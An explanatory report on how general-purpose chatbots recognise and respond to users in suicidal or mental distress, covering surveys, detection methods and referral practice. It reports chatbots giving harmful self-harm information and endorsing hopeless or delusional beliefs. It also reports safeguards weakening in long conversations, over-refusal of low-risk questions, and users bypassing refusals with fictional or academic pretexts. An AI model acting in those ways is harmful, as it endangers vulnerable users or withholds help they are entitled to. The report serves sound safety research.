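# How general-purpose chatbots should respond to mental distress: referral, redirection, stopping the conversation, and the meaning of wellness support

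## Why people bring distress to general-purpose chatbots

A general-purpose chatbot is a conversational AI system that a company offers for any task, such as drafting an email, explaining a tax form or planning a holiday. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT, which is the best known, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They run on large language models, programs that generate replies using patterns learned from very large amounts of text. People talk to these chatbots about stress, grief, self-harm and suicide, although their makers did not design them as mental health care and no authority has licensed them to provide it. Operators, the companies that make chatbots available to the public, therefore have to decide how the system should respond, and lawmakers have to decide when a supportive chat about someone's mood has become treatment.

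Two other kinds of product are similar to general-purpose chatbots. A companion chatbot can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. A common example is Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. Laws differ on whether general-purpose chatbots also count as companions. A mental health chatbot is one that its maker builds or markets for emotional support, therapy exercises or treatment. *SB 903* (2026), a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives Woebot and Wysa as examples. Both draw on cognitive behavioural therapy, an established treatment that works by changing unhelpful patterns of thought. Woebot answered from scripts its developers had written in advance, which made it predictable and rather limited. Its consumer app, which served roughly 1.5 million people, closed in 2025. The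 committee's analysis attributes the closure to difficulties with the US Food and Drug Administration's marketing rules and to competition from large language models such as ChatGPT.

So a product built for this purpose lost ground to general-purpose ones. The categories of chatbot also overlap in practice. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, 2026) lists Replika, which many people know as a companion, among the chatbots that companies market for mental health support. A user who opens ChatGPT every night to talk about a divorce is using a general-purpose product much as others use a companion.

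### How many people do this, and why

Published estimates of how many adults use chatbots for emotional support or mental health range from a tenth to more than a third, mostly because the surveys ask different questions of different people. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) found in February 2026 that 10% of US adults ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. A week later, the health policy organisation KFF (2026) began polling 1,343 US adults and found that 16% had used AI in the past year for information or advice about their mental health, which includes people who only looked up a symptom. When KFF asked about talking through personal concerns, as one would with a companion, the share was 9%, close to Pew's 10% for emotional support or advice.

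Higher figures need more careful interpretation. Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports that 37% of 2,000 UK adults had used a chatbot for their "mental health or wellbeing", a phrase broad enough to include much ordinary self-help. Ueda found that 35% used AI for mental health support at least weekly, but the respondents were Americans aged 18 to 49 from a commercial online panel, and Ueda cautions against treating them as nationally representative. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, describes a study that covered only adults who use generative AI. Nearly a third of them had turned to it for such help, as had almost half of those in severe psychological distress.

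Surveys published in 2026 agree that about one in five young people use chatbots for emotional support or mental health advice. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that 20% of adults under 30 say they get emotional support from chatbots, compared with 2% of those 65 and over. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. McBain's previous survey, in February and March 2025, found just over one in eight, according to Psychiatric News' *More Than One in Eight U.S. Youth Use AI Chatbots*.

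In the Mental Health UK poll, 66% of users reported using general-purpose chatbots and 29% reported using specialist ones such as Wysa or Woebot.

Speed is the reason people give most often. Among Americans who had used AI for any health question, 65% told KFF that a major reason was wanting quick information or support, 36% that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately, 19% that they could not afford to see a provider, and 18% that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. That last share rose to 38% among users under 30. In a separate West Health and Gallup survey of recent AI health users, 42% wanted help outside normal business hours and 18% were too embarrassed to talk to a person. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, use the same survey to show how strongly money matters. In households earning under $24,000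 a year, 32% had used AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more.

Those American answers also cover physical health, so they are only a rough guide to why people bring distress to chatbots. The British polls were specifically about mental health. Mental Health UK's respondents cited ease of access (41%), long waits for services (24%) and discomfort about discussing the subject with friends or family (24%). Mind's *Experts raise the alarm over rise in use of AI* (2026) found that 60% of people who had used chatbots for their mental health did so instead of formal support. Of that group, 18% could not get formal support, while 31% preferred the AI. Waiting lists and fees are clearly part of the explanation, but some people would still choose a chatbot if waits were shorter.

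People who already receive care also turn to chatbots. In McBain and colleagues' survey, young people who had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health were more likely to consult a chatbot than those who had not. Of the young people who consulted one, 63.3% had told nobody about it. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old with a therapist, attentive parents and a best friend, who disclosed her suicidal thoughts only to the chatbot before her death.

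Most users say the experience helped, but 11% of chatbot users surveyed by Mental Health UK reported receiving harmful information about suicide, and 9% said that using a chatbot had triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Ueda found that people with suicidal thoughts in the past year had about 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users, after adjustment for other characteristics. Because the survey was taken at a single point in time, it cannot show whether distress causes heavy use or results from it.

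### What OpenAI counted

Surveys depend on what people remember and will admit, but an operator can examine the conversations themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives estimates for three kinds of concern: suicide; psychosis (losing touch with reality, for instance through delusions) or mania (a state of abnormally high energy and impulsiveness); and emotional reliance (attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, obligations or wellbeing). The post gives only percentages. The newsletter Platformer converted them into head counts in *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, using ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

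| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Approximate people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

In the first row, the user figure counts only explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts without intent.

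To get these numbers, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and used a detection system to estimate how often such conversations occur in real traffic. Because these conversations are rare, even a low false positive rate can inflate the estimate. In a hypothetical example, if 1,500 people in a million express suicidal intent, a detector that catches 90% of them finds 1,350. If it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else, it adds nearly 1,000 false positives, making the estimate 0.23% instead of the true 0.15%. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and calls the figures initial, but its post doesn't give the detector's error rate, so readers cannot correct for false positives.

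The numbers are also not diagnoses, and their categories overlap, so adding up the rows would count some people twice. The weekly rate can't be converted to a yearly one because nobody outside the company knows how many of the same people return each week. The numbers miss users who hide what they intend, and they don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse. Platformer cites them alongside a figure from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, a US advocacy group: 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. Given how common such thoughts are, a service with 800 million users would have many suicidal users even if it had no effect on any of them.

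Platformer hoped for updated data within six months or a year. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes new safeguards and calls the high-risk cases rare, but gives no new prevalence figure. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) notes that OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026, but a report on one age group can't replace an updated estimate for all users. The 2025 percentages are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

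### From a bad day to immediate danger

Most distress is far from an emergency. People may be upset about a humiliating meeting or a breakup, sleeping badly for a month, or feeling flat in the weeks after a funeral. Others have a disorder that a clinician would diagnose and treat, such as major depression, and some may die within hours. How upset someone seems does not always show how much danger they are in, because a person can be frantic but safe, or calm with a suicide plan already made.

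Suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of ending one's life, has grades of its own. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* (2026), a guide for primary care clinicians, describes the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale as widely regarded as a global standard. The scale separates five levels:

1. a wish to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up;
2. thoughts of killing oneself, without any particular method in mind;
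3. thoughts that include a method, without intent to act;
4. thoughts with some intent to act, but no worked-out plan;
5. a specific plan, with intent to carry it out.

Clinicians often call the first level passive ideation and the rest active. The scale separately records behaviour, such as a past attempt or preparations for one, because a person's history can matter as much as their current thoughts. Intent, a plan or a recent attempt generally calls for urgent help, while a passive wish calls for further questions.

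Crisis lines serve people anywhere on this range, including those who are not suicidal. In the United States, people can call or text 988, the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, at any hour. A trained counsellor at a crisis centre listens, asks directly about suicidal thoughts and tries to establish whether the person is safe now. Together they may plan the next few hours, including who could come over, how to make the surroundings safer and whom to see in the morning. Many conversations end there. If the counsellor believes that a life is in immediate danger, the centre can involve emergency services, a possibility that deters some people from calling. The line helps people through immediate distress and points them toward longer-term care, but it does not offer a diagnosis or a course of treatment.

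### One conversation, four responses

A general-purpose chatbot can respond in four broad ways. It can recognise that the user may be at risk, refer them to human help, redirect the conversation, or stop it. Redirecting means declining part of a request and steering toward safety while the conversation continues. Stopping means either pausing until a set time has passed or a human has reviewed the case, or permanently ending the conversation or closing the account.

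A student might open a chatbot at eleven at night, two weeks before exams, and ask for a revision timetable. The chatbot makes one, but the student says that it is hopeless, and that they are already behind and have barely slept since Sunday. The chatbot trims the plan and suggests stopping work an hour before bed. So far this is wellness support, meaning help with everyday stress and habits, and few people would object to it. Around one in the morning, the student writes that they are so tired of all this that they don't want to wake up tomorrow.

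The student's sentence is hard to interpret because it nearly matches the first level of the Columbia scale, but many exhausted students say the same thing when they mean that they dread Thursday's paper. The earlier messages about sleep and hopelessness make the more serious reading more plausible, but they don't prove it. A chatbot that searches only for explicit words may miss the remark, while one that treats every such remark as an emergency will give crisis numbers to people who wanted sympathy. A friend would probably ask directly whether the student is thinking about suicide. If the chatbot does the same and uses the answer to judge how urgent the need is, it has begun something close to triage, which is ordinarily a clinician's job, and nothing on the screen tells the student that its role has changed.

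Suppose a student tells the chatbot that they sometimes think about suicide but wouldn't act on it. The chatbot can refer them to the 988 crisis line or the university's counselling service, or ask whether a flatmate is awake. The order matters, because a student who has told nobody may find it easier to knock on a flatmate's door than to call a stranger, or much harder.

The student might ignore all of it and keep typing. If they ask for information that could help them hurt themselves, redirection means the chatbot refuses that part, says why, and keeps talking about the night ahead and who could be with them. If they go back to the timetable, the chatbot has to decide whether to help with chemistry as though nothing had happened.

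The remaining option is to stop the conversation. This would prevent a long exchange in which the system's safeguards might gradually weaken, or in which it might produce a reply that makes matters worse. But it would also end the only conversation in which the student has talked about this, at an hour when the counselling service is shut and the flatmate is probably asleep.

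## How a chatbot recognises that a user may be at risk

If a student discussing revision with a chatbot writes that they don't want to wake up tomorrow, the chatbot can respond appropriately only if some part of the system picks out that sentence. Clinicians face the same task with far more information. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for AI companies and mental health professionals, describes risk assessment as a judgment that combines several kinds of signal. A person may state an intention outright or only hint at it, for instance by saying they are a burden or feel cut off from other people. Circumstances such as isolation, legal trouble or a recent loss are also signals. The strongest predictor is past behaviour, above all an earlier suicide attempt, and most chatbots have no access to that history.

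Even with all of this, suicide is hard to predict. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. A chatbot only has to recognise that someone may be at risk and needs a different kind of reply.

### Word lists, classifiers and the model itself

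The simplest detector is a list of words and phrases. A program compares each message with the list and, if it finds a match, blocks the reply or shows a crisis number. Saltz and Leibowicz report that all the companies they reviewed have at least a filter of this general kind, which reacts to words or phrases in a single message. Lists are fast, cheap to run and easy to inspect, but they flag harmless messages and miss worrying ones. A list may flag "This essay is killing me" and miss the student's sentence, which contains no word that an obvious list would include. If the operator adds "don't want to wake up", the filter will also flag people who say it because they dread going to work on Monday.

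A classifier replaces the list with a small AI model. Developers collect messages, have people label them as showing risk or not, and train the model to label new text the same way. The model then scores each new message or conversation, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the system acts. Suppose the student's sentence scores 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. A crisis banner would appear if the threshold were 0.5, but not if it were 0.7. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) admitted that ChatGPT had sometimes shown content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious the content was, and said the company was adjusting its thresholds.

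A classifier is also limited by the quality of its labels, and experts disagree most about mild cases. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked six clinical and other professionals to review definitions of five risk levels, from none to an actual suicide attempt. Only four of the six accepted the definition of "early signs", while at least five accepted each of the others. The student's messages before one in the morning would fall around the "early signs" level.

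Some systems use two classifiers in sequence. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs several of the researchers. The first classifier turns a message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and flags messages liberally so that it misses few signs of risk. A slower language model then rereads the flagged messages and removes likely false alarms. If it confirms the risk, Ash shows a banner with crisis resources, regardless of what the chatbot is writing.

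The conversational model can also detect risk. It generates each reply from the conversation so far, so the student's sleepless nights and talk of hopelessness can change how it interprets the last sentence. In a December 2025 post on user wellbeing, Anthropic describes shaping this judgment in Claude through training that rewards appropriate answers and through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Unlike a classifier, the model can resolve an ambiguity by asking the user about it. But its judgment produces no score for the operator to check, and training on human feedback tends to favour agreeable replies, which is a problem when the user has lost hope.

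Using both kinds of detector helps because they fail on different messages. In a sample of 20,000 Ash conversations, the classifiers missed 80 that clinicians confirmed showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but the conversational model had given crisis resources in 77 of them. One user had devised a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for urgency. The classifiers never flagged later messages in that code, but the conversational model interpreted them correctly. The case for two independent detectors also applies to ChatGPT and Claude, though the exact ratio may not, because the company was studying its own product and only users who had agreed to share their data.

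### Notes carried between conversations

A detector that checks only the current conversation can miss warning signs from earlier ones. Someone might describe a plan to harm themselves on Monday, then open a new chat on Thursday with a question that looks ordinary by itself. In May 2026 OpenAI described a way to address this, called safety summaries. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes about earlier messages that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI distinguishes them from the general memory that personalises replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when the system should create a note, how much earlier conversation it should draw on and how long it should be considered relevant.

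OpenAI tested the updates on simulated high-risk conversations. In cases that ran across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model in ChatGPT, gave the intended safe response 39% more often when the risk was suicide or self-harm and 52% more often when it was harm to others. In long single conversations, where the improvement came from better use of earlier messages, the gains were 50% for suicide and self-harm and 16% for harm to others. These gains are sizeable, but the post omits the starting rates, so readers can't tell how often the model still fails. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 40 safe responses in a hundred to 60, which leaves 40 failures, or from 60 to 90, which leaves 10.

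Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an inaccurate note can affect how ChatGPT responds to an innocent question days later. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes, which suggests that such effects are uncommon. The post doesn't state how long the notes are kept or mention any way for users to read or correct them.

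### Why most alarms can be wrong

Three measures describe how well a detector works. Sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom it flags. Specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it leaves alone. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who really are at risk. Only the first two belong to the detector alone. The third also depends on how common the risk is among the people it screens:

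positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15% for suicidal planning or intent would mean that 150 of every 100,000 users are at risk and 99,850 are not. A detector with 90% sensitivity would flag 135 of the 150. The number of false positives depends on the detector's specificity, and a small difference in specificity can determine whether most flagged users are actually at risk.

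| Specificity | At risk, flagged | At risk, missed | Not at risk, flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 135 | 15 | about 999 | about 12% |
| 99.9% | 135 | 15 | about 100 | about 57% |

For a service with 800 million weekly users, the first detector would raise about eight million false alarms a week and the second about 800,000. Each would miss about 120,000 people at risk. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

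The 0.15% figure came from imperfect detection. If the true rate were half that, only about 6% of alarms would be correct at 99% specificity, and about 40% at 99.9%.

Stamatis and colleagues tested a detector under easier conditions, using real conversations from Ash. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the software had labelled them, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The language model that the team used to audit conversations had flagged all six, along with five of the other 594, so its specificity was 99.2% and six of its eleven flags were right. With only six true cases, its real sensitivity could be anywhere from 54% to 100%. The 1% rate of such conversations was also several times higher than OpenAI's, as expected on a mental health app, although the two figures count different things. If the same model screened a population with a rate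 of 0.15%, about 15% of its flags would be right.

The team ran the auditing model four times on each conversation. At first, it sent clinicians every conversation that the model flagged at least once and the live classifiers had missed. This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with, so for the second batch the team required three flags out of four.

How many false alarms an operator can tolerate depends on what an alarm triggers. A banner that a student can ignore does little harm, even if most banners are unnecessary. Letting a stranger read the conversation or contacting a parent does much more, so a sensible operator would demand stronger evidence first. Legislators face a similar choice when they decide which messages trigger a legal duty, for example by using the term "credible crisis expression". Some laws also restrict the use of AI to detect mental states.

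### Messages that are hard to classify

Idioms cause trouble for word lists but are fairly easy for current language models. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) tested models on Chinese group chats between people and found that the models could reliably dismiss harmless keyword matches after seeing only 30% of a conversation.

Fiction is harder, partly because operators have to decide what they want to detect. Under Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm, detection covers fiction with significant themes of suicide and users who want advice about helping someone else in distress. A novelist writing about a character's suicide and a woman worried about her brother may therefore both see the crisis banner. If neither person is at risk, these are strictly false positives. But the sister may well want the helpline number, and the banner delays the novelist by only a few seconds.

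A fictional or academic purpose can also hide real danger. Saltz and Leibowicz cite the writer Django Ellenhorn, who has described being suicidal and getting past a chatbot's refusals by denying it and giving an innocent reason for asking. When Stamatis and colleagues added such a reason to a set of prompts about suicide and self-harm, the share of harmful responses rose from 12.7% to 58.1% for Kimi K2 and from 12.5% to 29.6% for DeepSeek V3, but fell from 29% to 23% for GPT-5.2. They tested the models without the extra safeguards of the consumer products, so these figures probably overstate how often an ordinary user would encounter harmful responses.

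Prior suicide attempts are among the most reliable indicators of future risk, but someone who mentions an overdose from ten years ago may be in no danger now, and a sudden switch to crisis language could end a useful conversation. Ash separates the decision to show a banner from the decision about how to reply, so its classifiers may bring up a banner while the conversational model continues discussing the past event in an ordinary tone.

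A psychiatric nurse and a patient might type exactly the same words, and a chatbot usually can't verify who is asking. A 2025 RAND study by McBain and colleagues used 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had sorted by risk. Gemini declined to give the number of people who die by suicide in the United States each year, and ChatGPT declined to name good online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. When Stamatis and colleagues put the same 30 questions to newer models, three versions of GPT-5 always answered the lowest-risk questions directly, while Gemini 3 Flash did so about half the time and Ash only 5% of the time. On questions that clinicians rated high-risk, one step below the top category, GPT-5.1 still answered directly 79% of the time, while Gemini 3 Flash and Ash never did. Each product made a different trade-off, and none consistently gave direct answers where that was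 safe while holding back on the other questions.

There is little evidence on detecting risk in languages other than English. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) compared a model trained on Arabic transcripts with one trained on English machine translations of the same calls. The English model found 16 of 18 high-risk calls and wrongly flagged six of the other 42. The Arabic model found 12 and wrongly flagged three. With only 18 high-risk calls, a single call changes sensitivity by more than five percentage points, and the study concludes that it cannot tell which model is better. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), which used simulated patients to test mental health conversations, reports that language and culture affect both what form safety failures take and when they occur.

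A message can signal risk without containing any alarming words. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (Moore et al., 2025) tested whether language models could safely replace therapists. In one test, a user mentions having just lost a job and then asks a factual question. The question is innocuous by itself, but after that news it could come from someone looking for a way to die. Models answered it without recognising the possible risk. Larger and newer models also responded inappropriately to serious conditions, so the researchers doubted that ordinary progress in AI would solve the problem.

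Rosebud, a company that makes a journaling app, later included a version of the job-loss scenario in a test of 22 models. Its *CARE Pilot Study Methodology* describes five single-message scenarios, from a passive wish not to wake up to requests whose danger is clear only from context. *Introducing CARE* reports that even the best model failed one of the five, and that 81% of models, including GPT-5, failed one particular scenario. A reply failed if it contained any information usable for self-harm. This standard is strict, and Rosebud has a commercial interest in the subject, but its scenarios were simpler than real conversations.

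Newer tests spread the hints over several messages. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose chatbots in 90 conversations with simulated users. It varied how much danger each user was in, from none to immediate, and how openly the user disclosed it, because a detector that works on frank users may fail on guarded ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes test conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. OpenAI reports significant gains over earlier models on all of these test sets, both with and without "safety context", a safeguard that combines signals across conversations. It also found the model less likely to refuse harmless requests, so the gains don't seem to come from refusing more requests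 overall. These conversations require the same inference as the job-loss question, and the results suggest that Moore's team was too pessimistic about newer models, though OpenAI designed and graded the tests itself.

### Why long conversations have been a weak point

In its August 2025 post, OpenAI said that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. OpenAI said, for example, that ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

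One likely cause is that developers have mostly trained and tested models on short exchanges. Another is that a model builds each new reply on the existing text, including its own earlier replies. If the chatbot has spent two hours agreeing that the student's situation is hopeless, further agreement is consistent with what came before. Anthropic tested this effect by having newer Claude models continue real conversations about mental health struggles from the middle, including some that older models had handled badly. The older Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in 36% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 73% and Opus 4.5 in 91%.

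Research outside mental health also finds that chatbots can become less reliable as a conversation goes on. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, found that the share of safe replies from three openly available models fell from at least 85% at the start to between 15% and 44% after about fifty replies to a persistent adversary. The decline continued even when the adversary's messages became milder. Reliability can also fall without an adversary. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, gave 17 models medical questions and found that spreading the possible answers over several turns made the models less accurate and less able to resist wrong suggestions.

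Detectors can also fail because the danger builds slowly. In the Chinese group chats, models recognised the most serious cases, those involving a suicide attempt, only after seeing most of the conversation. A classifier that scores each message separately may not flag any of them. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, reported in November 2025 that leading chatbots responded well to explicit crisis messages but missed "breadcrumbs", warning signs scattered over a longer exchange. *The Slow Drift of Support* describes a pattern in which long-running comfort gradually makes a user dependent, though a reviewer would not call any single reply a violation. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested current chatbots on real users' long conversations and found that the chatbots still showed behaviours typical of delusional spirals, in which a chatbot reinforces a user's false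 beliefs and the user returns with stronger ones.

Operators have improved on this since 2025, though unevenly. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of multi-turn scenarios about suicide and self-harm, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. Outside testers also saw progress. In March 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) found that Claude kept to its crisis response when testers posing as teenagers pushed back or tried to change the subject. But Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 acknowledges some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm, which the company largely addressed by changing the system prompt. Another company's app that uses the same model might not include that prompt. Anthropic's *System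 Card* (2026) for the next version, published in September, again found that the prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests in general, in both single messages and longer exchanges.

Liao and colleagues, at Singapore's media regulator and the research organisation FAR.AI, ran the most useful independent comparison of recent products. Between May and July 2026, they tested public chatbots in 20-turn conversations with simulated users, whose backgrounds and language reflected Singapore. Half of these users had suicidal thoughts and the other half had an explicit suicide plan. Another language model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each reply matched the seriousness of what the user had disclosed. It also flagged harmful behaviour, such as minimising the problem, endorsing hopeless beliefs or taking the place of professional care.

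| Chatbot | Risk fully recognised, suicidal thoughts | Risk fully recognised, explicit plan | Conversations with five or more harmful flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.3% | 100% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 76.7% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 96.7% | 35.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 70.0% | 82.5% |

It seems odd that three of the four chatbots did worse when the danger was more explicit, although Gemini's drop was small. The scoring rule may partly explain this, because a conversation did not count as fully recognised if the chatbot missed even one message about planning. The judge came from OpenAI, whose model had the best recognition scores, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a single judge may favour some companies' models. The test conversations were also only twenty turns long, whereas some users talk with a chatbot for months.

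Across the general-purpose chatbots, better recognition of risk was only weakly associated with fewer harmful replies (a correlation of −0.165). Grok recognised the risk in every conversation about suicidal thoughts, but 65% of those conversations still had five or more flags for harm. Claude recognised explicit plans less consistently than GPT-5.5 or Gemini but had the lowest harm rate of the four chatbots.

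## Referral to crisis lines, professionals, family and trusted contacts

When a chatbot recognises that a user may be at risk, it usually refers them to a crisis line, a clinician, a relative or a friend. These referrals differ mainly in how much they leave to the user. Someone who receives a phone number still has to decide to call it, find somewhere private and talk to a stranger. If the chatbot's operator messages the person's sister instead, the person does not have to do any of this, but loses control over who knows.

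| Form of referral | What the user still has to do | Who else learns of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| A number or advice in the reply | Read it, decide, dial and talk | Nobody, unless the user makes contact |
| A banner with a call or text button | Tap it and talk | Nobody, unless the user makes contact |
| A live transfer | Agree to it and keep talking | A counsellor or clinician |
| A message to a parent or trusted contact | Nothing at the time, though someone must set it up beforehand | A relative or friend, and sometimes a human reviewer |
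| A report to emergency services | Nothing | Police, paramedics or a local crisis team |

General-purpose chatbots mostly refer users to help by showing crisis line numbers and banners. Some commercial chatbots offer immediate support from mental health professionals, usually for a fee, according to *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a review of the ethics literature.

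### What the main operators do

ChatGPT gives crisis-line details to users who express suicidal intent. An August 2025 OpenAI post lists 988 for the United States, Samaritans for the United Kingdom and findahelpline.com, an online directory, for other countries. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT also encourages users to contact someone they trust or a mental health professional.

OpenAI can also contact other people itself. In September 2025, Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* described the company's plan to let parents link their accounts to their teenagers' and be notified when the system detects acute distress. Chakarian reported in 2026 that ChatGPT's safeguards for teenagers had failed to alert parents, although California law requires such alerts in some cases. In February 2026, Meta announced that Instagram would notify parents whose children search for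 suicide or self-harm, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune.

OpenAI added Trusted Contact, an optional feature for adults, in May 2026. The user names a person, who has to accept the invitation. If ChatGPT later detects that the user is talking about suicide or self-harm, it warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with the contact first. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case. If they find a serious safety concern, the contact receives a brief email, text message or in-app notice saying that self-harm came up in a potentially worrying way and encouraging them to check in. The notice includes no chat details or transcripts. OpenAI told NPR that adoption had been good but gave no numbers.

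Claude's users may see a crisis banner. Its helplines come from ThroughLine, a company that maintains a verified directory covering more than 170 countries, according to Anthropic's December 2025 post on user wellbeing. In a statement quoted by Northeastern University, Anthropic also says it has trained Claude to approach these situations with care. Megan Jones Bell, a senior director at Google, described its practice more generally, telling Axios for *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) that Google applies its long-standing approach to crisis support to its AI tools.

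A partnership with a directory helps keep phone numbers accurate, but it doesn't bring a counsellor into the conversation. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health, told NPR that companies should work more closely with services such as 988, perhaps by having a trained person join the chat. If a counsellor spent twenty minutes with each of the roughly 1.2 million people in OpenAI's weekly estimate for suicidal planning or intent, that would take 400,000 hours a week, or the full-time work of 10,000 people, before counting false alarms.

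In 2025 OpenAI said that it did not refer self-harm cases to law enforcement, citing privacy, although its reviewers could refer a user who posed an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else.

### How often chatbots refer

In an early test, general-purpose chatbots referred a simulated teenager to help much more often than companion chatbots did. Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, examined 25 widely used chatbots, 15 of them companions and 10 general-purpose. One investigator played a teenager in 75 conversations about suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or substance use, and two paediatricians rated the transcripts without knowing which chatbot had written them. General-purpose chatbots recognised the need for professional care in 27 of 30 conversations and referred the teenager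 to a specific resource in 22. Companions recognised the need in 18 of 45 and gave a referral in 5. Brewster cautioned in Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* that the team had not compared the chatbots with actual clinicians, so the overall quality of the advice is hard to judge. The results also date from the first half of 2025, and operators have since replaced many of the models.

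A mental health label did not guarantee a good response either. In a 2025 study in *Scientific Reports*, Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski tested 29 chatbots, 24 intended for mental health care and five general-purpose. They sent messages based on the Columbia scale, simulating a user whose risk rose step by step. None of the chatbots met the criteria for an adequate response, 15 met relaxed criteria for a marginal one, and 14 were inadequate. They commonly failed to provide emergency contact information. In Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, Piotrowski suggests that a chatbot could quickly identify risk and direct the person to a specialist at once, but few of the tested chatbots could have done even that.

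A much larger study, *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), from the AI data company Scale AI, appeared in October 2026, when Nix (2026) reported on it for TIME in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Each conversation had its own checklist of what a good reply should do, with almost ten items on average. Some items concerned recognising the crisis, and others concerned resources, such as naming the right crisis service or suggesting a particular safety step. The team ran 25 models on every conversation three times, and a panel of three language models marked each final reply against the checklist.

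In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every recognition item, it then missed at least one resource item. The rate ranged from 15.9% for the strongest model to 69.6% for the weakest. A reply can miss one item and still offer help. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the failures and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help during the conversation, and 77% named a crisis line or an emergency service. The 5.5% that offered no route amount to roughly 2% of the conversations in which a model had recognised the crisis. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) misreads the 35.3% figure as meaning that in about 35% of conversations the models knew a user was suicidal and did not direct them to a hotline.

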